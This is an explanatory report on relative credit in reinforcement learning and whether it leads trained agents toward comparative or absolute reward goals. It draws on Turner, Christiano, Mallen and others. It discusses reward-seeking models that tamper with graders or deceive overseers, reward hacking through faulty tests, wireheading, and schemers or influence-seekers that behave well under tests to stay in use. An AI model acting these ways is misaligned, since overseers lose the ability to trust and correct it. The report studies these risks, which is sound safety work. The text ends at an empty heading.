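# Whether relative credit gives trained agents comparative or absolute goals

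## How relative credit works and what a comparative goal would be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Most current methods strengthen a behavior in proportion to how far its reward exceeded some standard, rather than to the reward itself. The standard is usually the result the system typically gets in the same situation. This report calls the practice relative credit.

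Relative credit matters to AI safety because it may affect what a trained system ends up wanting. Some researchers argue that a process that credits only better-than-usual results cannot produce an agent that wants reward as such, and others dispute the inference. Judging the argument requires the arithmetic of the update and an exact definition of what it would mean for an agent to want to beat a standard.

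### The training loop

The agent is the system that learns, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most modern methods, the policy assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. A large language model is a policy in this sense. The situation is the prompt plus any text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. One can also treat a whole answer as a single action.

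Training repeats a short cycle. In the version for language models that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates answers to prompts from a training set, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. One complete sampled try is an attempt, or rollout. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, which may be a learned reward model, a set of automatic tests or a human. The return is the total reward that follows an action. Some methods discount later rewards in this total, but language model training usually does not, and when an answer gets one score at the end, the return is that score.

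The classic rule for turning scores into changes of weights is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In its barest form, after the agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward r, every weight θ changes by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave the action it took, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. A large reward moves the weights far in that direction, a small one moves them a little, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If every reward is positive, every action becomes more probable each time the agent tries it, and the good actions end up more probable than the bad ones only because their updates are larger.

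Williams's definition of REINFORCE already included a second ingredient, the baseline b:

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Now an action gains probability only if its reward exceeded b, and loses probability if its reward was below b. Williams's example of a baseline is a running average of past rewards, which shifts a little toward each new reward.

The most common baseline today is an estimate of how well the agent usually does from the situation at hand. Two quantities make this precise. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy picks the action as well. Their difference is the advantage, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, define in the standard way:

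A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Since V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, the advantage averages to zero under the policy. An action the agent takes can be better than average only if the agent sometimes takes another that is worse than average. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action's advantage is zero, however large its reward.

Nobody knows the true V for a language model, so training methods estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which trained the original ChatGPT, uses a second network called the critic. The critic learns to predict the return at each token, and PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual return. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 64) and subtracts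 their average reward from the reward of each. DeepSeek dropped the critic to save computing resources, since a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself and is hard to train when only the last token of an answer gets a score.

GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The effect is easiest to see with pass/fail grading, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), where a program gives each answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. If two attempts in a group of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a credit of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If six of the eight pass, each passing attempt gets only +0.58, a third as much credit for the same reward of 1. If all eight pass or all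 eight fail, every attempt gets zero credit.

### Why the baseline cancels

Subtracting a baseline looks like a change to what the agent learns. On average it isn't one, provided the baseline does not depend on which action the agent happened to sample. The baseline's average contribution to the update, leaving out the learning rate, is its value times ∇ log π(a|s), summed over actions with each weighted by its probability:

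Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so the probability in front cancels. The probabilities of all actions add up to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Raising the probability of one action has to lower the probability of others, so the effects of a constant added to every reward cancel out in the expected update to the policy.

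Williams proved the general result that, under a common learning rate α, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward, with or without a baseline and whatever the baseline's value. This expected reward is the plain reward, with nothing subtracted. So a method that credits each action by comparison still moves toward policies that earn more in absolute terms.

The baseline may depend on the situation, the weights or past rewards. The proof fails if the baseline depends on the sampled action, which can happen when the attempts in a group affect one another's rewards. GRPO's group mean breaks this condition slightly even when the attempts are independent, because it includes each attempt's own reward. In that case the only effect is to shrink the average update by a fraction 1/N, where N is the group size. The leave-one-out baseline, a variant that Lambert describes,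 avoids the shrinkage by averaging only the other attempts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is not a baseline and changes how much each prompt counts in training relative to the others.

### Two actions

The smallest possible example shows how far the comparison reaches. An agent chooses between two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂. It stores a number for each, a logit, θ₁ and θ₂, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, so that

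p₁ = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)), and p₂ = 1 − p₁

Raising θ₁ makes action 1 more probable and action 2 less so. In numbers, the derivative of log p₁ with respect to θ₁ is p₂, and the derivative of log p₂ with respect to θ₁ is −p₁. Now apply REINFORCE with no baseline and a learning rate of one. With probability p₁ the agent takes action 1 and θ₁ changes by r₁p₂. With probability p₂ it takes action 2 and θ₁ changes by −r₂p₁. The expected change is therefore

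p₁ · r₁p₂ − p₂ · r₂p₁ = p₁p₂(r₁ − r₂)

With a baseline b, the two terms become p₁(r₁ − b)p₂ and −p₂(r₂ − b)p₁. The parts containing b cancel, so the sum is the same as with raw reward and depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Policy-gradient credit is therefore comparative in expectation even without a baseline. Adding one only makes the comparison explicit in each sample.

Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore have the same average effect on the agent as rewards of 1001 and 1000. The table shows the calculation for an agent that starts out equally likely to take either action.

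| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Baseline | Change in θ₁ after sampling action 1 | Change in θ₁ after sampling action 2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1001 and 1000 | none | +500.5 | −500 | +0.25 |
| 1001 and 1000 | 1000.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The last column is constant, but the third row is not a sensible way to train an agent. After one step, the agent would be almost certain to repeat whichever action it tried first, and it would not try the other again in any run of realistic length. The equivalence is exact in every sample only when the baseline moves with the rewards. Otherwise, it holds for the average update but not for the path a particular agent takes.

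*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied how much the baseline can affect the course of learning. It took a two-action problem with rewards 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. Every action the agent tried became more probable, including the worse one. The agents used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the sampled action was improbable. Over 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents settled on the worse action. Any constant baseline strictly between 0 and 1 removes the problem, since both possible samples then push toward the better action. Williams had made the same point about a baseline between the two rewards, and had expected plain REINFORCE without one to get stuck sometimes too. For the two-action case, Chung and colleagues proved that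 plain REINFORCE does eventually reach the better action, whatever the baseline, though it can take a long time.

With more than two actions, the standard of comparison visibly moves as the agent learns. The general formula, which Mei and colleagues give for the exact gradient, is that the logit of action a changes in proportion to

π(a) · (r(a) − the policy's average reward)

For two actions this reduces to the expression above. With three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, a set that Chung and colleagues used in other experiments, an agent that starts by choosing evenly has an average reward of about 0.57, so the logits of the best and middle actions both rise. Once the agent's average passes 0.7, the middle action's logit falls, although its reward has not changed. Mei and colleagues proved that with fixed rewards and exact gradients, the agent ends up choosing the best action, and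 the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

### Absolute and comparative goals

The training program uses relative credit to update the agent, but the arithmetic of that update doesn't require the agent to have a comparative goal, which would show in what it chooses. In GRPO, for instance, the program computes the group's mean only after sampling and scoring the attempts, so the policy produces each answer without access to the mean its score will be compared with.

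The reference point, B, is the level an outcome is compared with. An agent has an absolute goal for some quantity if it prefers more of that quantity regardless of B. An agent with an absolute goal for reward therefore ranks outcomes by its total reward, R. An agent with a comparative goal wants to exceed the reference point, so it ranks outcomes by R − B, or perhaps only by whether R is greater than B. Lowering B helps it achieve this goal just as raising R does.

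As long as nothing the agent does can affect the reference point B, ranking options by R − B and ranking them by R lead to identical choices, so good performance in training is no evidence of which goal the agent has. An agent that cares only about whether it beats B can choose differently even then. With B at 5, it would take a sure 6 over an even chance of 0 or 20, although the gamble has a higher average reward. When the agent can affect B, ranking by R − B and ranking by R can also lead to different choices. One way to test for a comparative goal is to see whether the agent would accept less reward if that lowered B by more.

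Suppose one option gives a reward of 10 and leaves the reference point at 11, while another gives a reward of 6 and lowers the reference point to 4. An agent with an absolute goal for reward chooses the first option, while an agent with a comparative goal chooses the second, which puts it 2 above the reference point instead of 1 below. The comparative agent makes the same choice whether it cares about the size of the margin or only about beating the reference point.

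The test requires R to include all the reward the agent will get from the choice, both now and later, because an agent with an absolute goal will take 6 now if a lower standard brings it 20 afterwards. Refusing the trade does not by itself show that the agent's goal is to maximize reward. A coding model that cares only about fixing the bug would also refuse if the trade meant leaving the bug in place, and it may have no goal involving reward.

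The answer can also depend on the reference point. Three reference points come up in practice, and an agent would have to lower each in a different way.

V(s) is the agent's own average return from state s, which a critic is trained to predict. The advantage averages to zero, so the agent can beat its current average on particular occasions, but its shortfalls on others cancel those gains exactly. The agent could lower this reference point only by becoming consistently worse at the task.

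An agent's past record lags behind its present ability, so a steadily improving agent can keep beating it. Williams's running average is such a record. It is also the easiest of the three to lower on purpose. If each new reward counts for a tenth of the running average, an agent that normally scores 10 can lower its average to 9 by deliberately scoring 0 once. Its next score of 10 then counts as better than usual.

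GRPO compares each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt. The attempts all come from the same policy, so the group's expected score equals the agent's own average, though a particular group may score higher or lower by chance. A single attempt can do little to change the group's average unless the attempts can interfere with one another. In a group of 64, an attempt that deliberately gives up one point of reward lowers the group's average by 1/64 of a point.

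## The argument that relative credit undercuts reward-seeking

A reward-seeker is a model that represents its grader or reward and lets its beliefs about what earns reward guide its behavior. Safety researchers worry that a capable reward-seeker would tamper with the grader, or deceive the people who run it, whenever that paid better than doing the task. If relative credit ruled such a goal out, one of their main concerns about training would lose much of its force. The argument that it does has four steps:

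1. Training changes a model in proportion to the advantage of what it did, not in proportion to the reward.
2. The advantage carries no absolute level. Adding 1,000 to every reward leaves every advantage as it was.
3. Training instills whatever it credits.
4. Trained agents therefore come to want to do better than usual, and not to get reward.

Step 1 is standard, and *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, states it for PPO. Step 2 is the arithmetic of the baseline. Step 3 is a loose version of a view that Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, put forward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner concluded that trained agents will not primarily value reward, but his argument was about what an agent is thinking about while it learns rather than baselines, and he did not claim that agents would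 want to beat their own average. Step 4 therefore goes further than the sources of the other three. The most similar idea is in a brief entry in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay by Alex Mallen, on "zero-sum" reward-seekers, which want more reward than other attempts at the same input would get.

### Whether the level of reward drops out

The claim that no absolute level enters training is false for the critic, the network that predicts return in PPO. After each attempt, the critic's prediction moves part of the way toward the return the agent got. Suppose the return is always 10, and the critic starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap each time. It predicts 1 after one attempt, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three, and it settles at 10. If the return were always 1,010, it would settle at 1,010. Each update is proportional to the difference between the return and the prediction,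 but the critic learns an absolute quantity, so a network trained on a purely relative signal can still learn something absolute.

In many reinforcement learning systems the policy and the critic share layers, so the updates that train the critic to predict return also change computations that the policy uses to act. A commenter on Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) argued that for practical purposes the policy in such a system gets all the information about reward that it needs. This matters less for language models, because PPO's critic, as Lambert describes it, is a separate network, and GRPO has no critic. Having information about reward also doesn't make reward the policy's goal, since a policy could carry an accurate estimate of its return in the shared layers and not use it to choose actions.

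The level of reward also matters when the agent controls how long an attempt lasts. Suppose an agent can either work for one more step, for a reward of r, or stop, for no further reward. If it works half the time, its average return is r/2, so the advantage of working is r/2 and the advantage of stopping is −r/2. With r = 1, training makes it work more. If we subtract 2 from the reward for every step, working gives a reward of −1, its advantage becomes −0.5, and training teaches the agent to stop. If the agent can work for up to ten steps, this change lowers the best possible return from 10, for working to the end, to 0, for stopping at once.

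No baseline can undo this change. A constant c added to the reward at every step adds c times the number of steps to the return, and the number of steps depends on what the agent does. Zero is a meaningful level here because it is the reward the agent gets after it stops. Discounting has a similar effect even when there is only one reward at the end, since a constant added to that reward counts for more if the agent finishes sooner. Language model training mostly avoids the problem by giving each answer a single undiscounted score at the end, so an added constant affects long and short answers equally. The reward level would matter again in tasks that reward or penalize a model at each step, such as with a per-token penalty to discourage rambling.

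Even if the level drops out completely, it wouldn't follow that the agent has a comparative goal. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, utilities have no fixed zero, much as temperature has a different zero in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose an agent that wants as much reward as possible must choose between a sure 6 and an even chance of 0 or 14. It takes the gamble, which is worth 7 on average. If 1,000 is added to every outcome, it still takes the gamble, at 1,007 against 1,006. Adding a constant changes neither its choices nor the advantage, yet by construction it has an absolute goal for reward. A signal with no absolute level is therefore what one would expect to suit a reward maximizer, so the missing level can't be evidence that the agent wants to beat a standard instead.

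### What an update strengthens

The claim that training instills what it credits is ambiguous. "What it credits" could mean the advantage, which is the quantity in the update formula, or whatever the model was doing when it earned the credit. Turner's view is about what the model was doing, and it doesn't support the conclusion about comparative goals.

Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is computing things about trash, cans and how to move its arm, so each press strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button updates it, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed. He says reward "chisels" habits of thought into the agent, and the agent ends up caring about trash. He allows that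 reward can also strengthen thoughts about reward, if they are already present. Someone who eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be has that thought reinforced too, and can gradually come to act for the sake of reward.

If Turner's argument rules out agents that want reward, it also rules out agents that want advantage, meaning agents that aim to beat their own average. A robot putting trash away isn't comparing this attempt with its usual performance. The training program makes that comparison afterwards. In GRPO, the other attempts in the group affect how much credit a passing answer gets, but that credit still goes to whatever produced the answer, such as a good method for solving equations. The baseline sets the size and sign of the update, but what the update can strengthen depends largely on the model's computations during the attempt. Training could therefore strengthen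 a wish to do better than usual in this way only if the model were already thinking about its usual performance.

In November 2022, in one of two relevant revisions to his account, Turner withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because it isn't true in general. He replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Relative credit shows why the weaker wording is safer. When an action falls short of the baseline, the update makes it less probable and so makes alternatives more probable, including ones the agent did not try that time.

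The second revision was larger. Turner's original case assumed that the agent knows nothing about reward early in training, which fits a robot but not a language model. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), Turner retracted that part. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training may be able to strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He also suspects that models have absorbed the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI and may come to act it out. Presumably they have also read about leaderboards and personal bests, so comparative goals could arise the same way. Turner now rates reward optimization as more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

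Turner's standard for being wrong is demanding. When the model can either get more reward or complete the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He supports his prediction with an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence about tampering but weak evidence about whether a model picks its answers for the score they will get. Turner concedes that nobody can reliably test why a model took an action, and that even a model that mentions reward in its reasoning may only mean that it wants to do well. Measurements from the training of OpenAI's model o3 bear on this question more directly.

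### Whether the model sees the standard

Ringer reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The model never receives its reward during training, so he infers that whatever goal it learns will not be to get more reward. He compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any of them a biscuit.

In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that this description fits plain REINFORCE best. Many other methods add a baseline or value function that learns directly from rewards, and some let the agent plan using predicted rewards. Ringer replied that a baseline makes no difference to the policy network, which still only maps observations to actions. The reader agreed that the value function is the part that learns from reward in those methods, though planning methods remained a harder case. Ringer was right about PPO, leaving aside versions in which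 the policy and value function share layers.

His reply is hard to use in the argument about relative credit, because a policy that never sees its reward never sees its advantage either. If a model can't come to want something it never sees, it can't come to want to beat its baseline. A language model, however, can want things it has only read about, and it can often guess that a program will run tests on its code. If that is enough for it to form a goal about its score, it could come to want a high score at least as easily as an above-average one. I can't find a reading of "seeing" on which a model could form the comparative goal but not the absolute one, unless the model sees its advantage and not its reward.

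In CoinRun, a video game that Ringer discusses, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running right and ignored it. Going for the coin and going right had earned identical reward in training, so the reward didn't favor either one. Wanting reward and wanting to beat a standard that the agent can't affect are likewise indistinguishable in training, so the reward may not settle which one an agent learns.

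### The reply from selection

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor reward-seeking over time. Turner had already addressed this point in the essay, arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that mainly pursue it. Turner also argued that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red things.

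Christiano thought this defense needed reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which it rarely does. Lukas Finnveden gave the example that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want to complete the task from its early examples, before reward and task completion diverged. He added that regularization, a pressure on the weights that is separate from reward, could favor a policy that scores a little lower.

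Relative credit doesn't weaken Christiano's side of this dispute. Suppose one coding task in ten has a faulty test that rejects correct solutions. On half its attempts, a model solves the task honestly and averages a reward of 0.9. On the other half, it writes whatever will pass the tests and averages 1. Its overall average is 0.95, so the test-passing approach has an advantage of +0.05 and the honest one −0.05. The comparison with the average therefore strengthens the reward-directed approach. If no tests were faulty, both approaches would average 1 and have zero advantage, and the model could keep whichever motive it had picked up first, as Turner expects.

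A toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that reward-seeking also becomes more likely to emerge as training tasks become more diverse, and that enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability of reasoning about reward. A habit of asking what will score well can gain credit on every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind. The result depends on the assumption that improvements to this habit carry over between tasks, which can't be tested in a toy model.

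### Fitness-seekers and clipping

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, generalizes the selection reply. It identifies the patterns of thought that would, during training, lead to actions that cause those same patterns to shape the AI's behavior once it is in use. Mallen describes three families that do this as well as possible. Fitness-seekers want that influence itself, or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want influence as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior.

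Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. Mallen also describes return-on-the-action seekers, which care only about the return that follows their current action. If a model gets one score at the end of an attempt, every action has the same return, and these agents behave just like reward-seekers. If rewards arrive at several points, different actions can have different returns, and Mallen expects training to favor these agents over reward-seekers, because return is closer than reward to what determines the update.

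One could extend his reasoning to say that the advantage is closer still, but if the agent can't affect the baseline, seeking advantage and seeking return lead to the same choices on average and earn the same credit, so selection doesn't favor either. Selection could favor a comparative goal only if the agent can move the baseline or the update isn't proportional to the advantage.

PPO's updates aren't proportional to the advantage because clipping limits how much one round of training can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond some point, a higher return brings no more reinforcement. A simplified version of this limit is a cap that counts any advantage above 2 as 2 and any below −2 as −2. An agent whose usual return is 5 can take a sure 6 or an even chance of 0 or 20. The gamble has the higher average advantage, +5 against +1, but the cap counts its outcomes as −2 and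 +2, which average to zero, so the sure 6 gets more credit.

Mallen suggests that clipping might favor influence-seekers, which want to be selected by whatever means, over agents that want return. Mallen's other suggestion is that the agent might still want return but care little about very large amounts, as though it were maximizing a bounded function of return. These agents would choose differently if the usual return rose to 15, perhaps because the agent had learned a better third option that was now unavailable. Under the cap, the sure 6 would then count as −2 and the gamble still as zero. An influence-seeker that could estimate its baseline would switch to the gamble, as would an agent that wanted only to beat its usual return. An agent with a fixed bounded function of return would have no reason to change its choice.

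Mallen presents the remark about clipping as a theoretical possibility and gives no experiment to support it. If he is right, that would be a problem, because he expects influence-seekers to be harder to catch than reward-seekers. If a credible test offered high reward for openly bad behavior, a reward-seeker should behave badly to get the reward, while an influence-seeker would behave well to stay in use.

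## A repeated choice between a small and a large reward

The argument is easiest to test on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly faces the same choice and its actions don't change the reward for each option. Turner and Einhorn use one in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* to try to explain mode collapse, the tendency of a trained policy to narrow to one output when others are almost as good. In their example, pizza gives a reward of 10 and cookies give 11. PPO ends up choosing cookies essentially every time, which they attribute to the advantage.

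If relative credit taught an agent only to do better than usual, one might expect the pull toward cookies to end early, because once the agent usually picks cookies, a cookie is no longer better than usual.

### Why the push toward cookies never stops

Let q be the probability that the agent picks cookies. Its average reward is 10 + q, so cookies have an advantage of 1 − q and pizza has an advantage of −q. Turner and Einhorn use a simplified update that adds the chosen action's advantage directly to that action's logit. When the baseline is the agent's average reward, this has the same average effect as REINFORCE with a learning rate of one. The table follows an agent that starts equally likely to pick either food and happens to pick pizza on its third attempt.

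| Attempt | Chance of cookies before | Average reward before | Choice | Credit | Chance of cookies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.50 | cookies | +0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 10.62 | cookies | +0.38 | 71% |
| 3 | 71% | 10.71 | pizza | −0.71 | 83% |
| 4 | 83% | 10.83 | cookies | +0.17 | 85% |
| 5 | 85% | 10.85 | cookies | +0.15 | 87% |

The credit for cookies falls from 0.50 to 0.15, although the reward is 11 every time. Either choice still makes cookies more likely next time, because picking cookies raises their logit and picking pizza lowers pizza's. The credit for cookies reaches zero only if the agent has no chance of picking pizza, so the push toward cookies weakens but never stops.

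If the steps are small, the odds of choosing cookies over pizza grow roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A smaller gap between the rewards only slows this growth. If the reward for cookies were 10.01, the agent would need about a hundred times as many attempts to reach the same odds.

This holds even without an exact baseline or small steps. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that REINFORCE with sampled rewards reaches the best action if the learning rate is a small enough constant. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the proof to any constant learning rate and any finite number of actions, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. The agent keeps trying at least two actions indefinitely, because softmax updates to a favorite action shrink as its probability nears one.

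The shrinking credit also gives the agent no reason to go back to pizza, even if it somehow wanted credit for its own sake. An agent that picks cookies 99% of the time gets +0.01 for a cookie and −0.99 for pizza.

### Beating a fixed past self

The same reasoning applies to tasks with many steps, through an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted rewards. Let J be a policy's expected return over a whole attempt. Without discounting, and for attempts that come to an end, the identity is

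J(new) − J(old) = E_new [ Σₜ A_old(sₜ, aₜ) ]

On the right, the new policy acts, and we score each action by how much better it is than what the old policy would usually have got from the same point. The sum of these scores, averaged over many attempts, is exactly the difference between the two policies' returns.

To see why, write the old policy's advantage at step t as the expected value of

rₜ + V_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)

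This is the reward for the step, plus what the old policy would expect from the next situation, minus what it would expect from the present one. When we add up the steps, every V_old except the first cancels, because it is added in one step and subtracted in the next. The value after the end of the attempt is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus V_old(s₀), the return the old policy would expect from the starting point. Averaging over attempts gives J(new) − J(old).

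The choice between pizza and cookies has only one step. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly and the new one picks cookies 90% of the time. Under the old policy, cookies have an advantage of +0.5 and pizza −0.5, so the average advantage of the new policy's choices is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's expected reward is 10.9, which is also 0.4 higher than the old policy's 10.5.

The old policy is fixed when the new one is compared with it, so J(old) is a constant, and the policy that beats the old one by the most is the one with the highest return. Successive margins also add up. A policy that improves from 10.5 to 10.7 and then to 10.9 beats its predecessor by 0.2 each time, and its reward rises by 0.4 in total. An agent with the absolute goal of maximizing reward and an agent with the comparative goal of repeatedly beating its past self by as much as possible would therefore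 both pick cookies.

Kakade and Langford turned repeated improvement into an explicit algorithm, conservative policy iteration. It searches for a policy with a positive average advantage over the current one, mixes a little of it into the current policy, and repeats until it finds no advantage above a chosen threshold. Each update improves the return, and the number of updates has a fixed upper limit.

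The algorithm can still stop well short of the best policy. It averages advantages over the situations the current policy reaches from its starting points, while the identity depends on the situations the new policy would reach. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that chooses at random would need about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Until then, the agent has no reward to learn from, and every advantage it estimates is zero. This problem limits learning from raw reward just as much, so it doesn't favor a comparative goal over an absolute one.

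### Subtracting the action's own value

Turner and Einhorn proposed the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. A TD error is the gap between a predicted return and an updated estimate of it. ACTDE subtracts Q(s,a), the return the agent expects from the action it took, instead of V(s), the return it expects on average over all actions. In a bandit problem, the credit is the reward minus the agent's current estimate for the option it chose.

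Suppose both estimates start at 0 and jump to the observed reward after one try. The first pizza gets a credit of 10, which the update adds to pizza's logit, and every later pizza gets 10 − 10 = 0. The first cookie gets 11, and later cookies get 0. If the logits started out equal, they stay 1 apart once both have been tried, and the softmax function gives pizza a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%, and cookies 73%.

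Adding 1,000 to both rewards would change neither this final split nor the one that ordinary advantage training approaches, yet ordinary advantage training ends in maximization and ACTDE doesn't. Ordinary advantage training compares each reward with the average over all actions, so the better action keeps getting some positive credit while the agent still has a chance of picking the worse one. ACTDE compares the reward with the expected reward of the action taken, so the credit falls to zero once the agent can predict that reward. Because this baseline depends on the sampled action, the proof that baselines cancel doesn't cover it. A commenter on the post pointed out that an earlier method, Q-Prop, also used an action-dependent baseline, but added a correction term because its designers did not want to change which policy was best.

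The split of 27% to 73% also depends on the learning rate of the estimate, a setting unrelated to the rewards. If the estimate closes only a tenth of its gap to the reward after each try, pizza gets a credit of 10, then 9, then 8.1 and so on, for a total of 100. Cookies get a total of 110. The logits then end up 10 apart instead of 1, and the agent picks cookies 99.995% of the time. Turner and Einhorn note in an appendix that this learning rate should control the total amount of reinforcement. In this example, it also determines whether ACTDE visibly avoids mode collapse.

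The agent can also take a very long time to reach its final split. After its first pizza, with the fast estimate, it favors pizza by e¹⁰ to 1, so it will need about 22,000 more attempts on average before it tries a cookie. With rewards of 0 and 1, it would reach the same final split within a few attempts. Turner and Einhorn suspected something like this, and wondered in the same appendix whether raising every reward might cause temporary mode collapse.

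An agent that adopted ACTDE's comparison as its goal would want each option to turn out better than it expected of that option. Once it knew the rewards for pizza and cookies, neither could exceed its expectations, so it would have no preference between them. The trained policy nevertheless picks cookies 73% of the time, because of the credit it received while its estimates were still wrong. Even in this simple case, then, the policy's preference differs from the comparison used in the update.

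A more common training method produces the same 27% and 73%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the probabilities it had before training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1 and an original model that chooses evenly, cookies are worth 11 − 0.38 and pizza is worth 10 + 0.62 after the penalty. Both come to 10.62, so neither has an advantage. Training with ordinary relative credit stops here because the penalized reward is at its maximum, whereas training with ACTDE stops because its credit has fallen to zero.

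### The wireheading figure

Wireheading means getting reward by taking over the reward signal instead of doing the task. To show that ACTDE limits it, Turner and Einhorn imagine an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and that already wireheads 99% of the time. They state that ACTDE would leave the agent eating pizza 0.02% of the time and wireheading 99.98% of the time.

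These numbers don't follow from the rewards. Under the post's rule, pizza gains 10 logits and wireheading gains 100, which multiplies the odds for wireheading by e⁹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10³⁹. The odds started at 99 to 1, so they end at about 10⁴¹ to 1. The published split has odds of only about 5,000 to 1, which would require a reward difference of about 4 instead of 90.

Turner and Einhorn's qualitative claim still holds, since the push toward wireheading is finite. But an agent that eats pizza once in 10⁴¹ choices always wireheads for practical purposes. A finite push keeps an agent from almost always choosing a bad option only if the difference in reward is small.

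### The prisoner's dilemma test

Einhorn tested whether ACTDE also avoids collapse when a neural network learns the policy and the estimates. He trained minGPT, a small language model, with three layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward was 2 for defecting after cooperating, 0.5 for cooperating twice in a row, −0.74 for defecting twice in a row, and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, the best strategy was to alternate. Starting from cooperation, alternating gave a total discounted reward of 1.49, compared with 1.26 for defecting every time and 1.00 for cooperating every time.

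PPO moved to alternation almost immediately and stayed there, with nearly identical results in every run. ACTDE also favored alternation at first but then drifted back toward a mixture of strategies, and its results varied from trial to trial. Its probability of alternating, averaged over 10 trials, rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% by 10,000 epochs. A softmax over the strategies' returns would give alternation a probability of about 42%.

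Turner and Einhorn couldn't tell where the drift would end. After a run with different rewards, they leaned toward thinking that ACTDE was slowly approaching equal probabilities for all strategies, and so would eventually lose what it had learned about which one gets the highest reward. They write that this would be disappointing. The results also changed with details such as how they normalized the advantages and which loss function they used to train the value estimates.

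The experiment is good evidence that ACTDE resists collapse in a tiny network, and weak evidence for the predicted stopping point. It is not evidence about large models. Einhorn planned to compare the methods on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models never learned to play. After writing the post, Turner also came to doubt that human-feedback training causes as much of the mode collapse in language models as he had thought.

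### What causes the collapse

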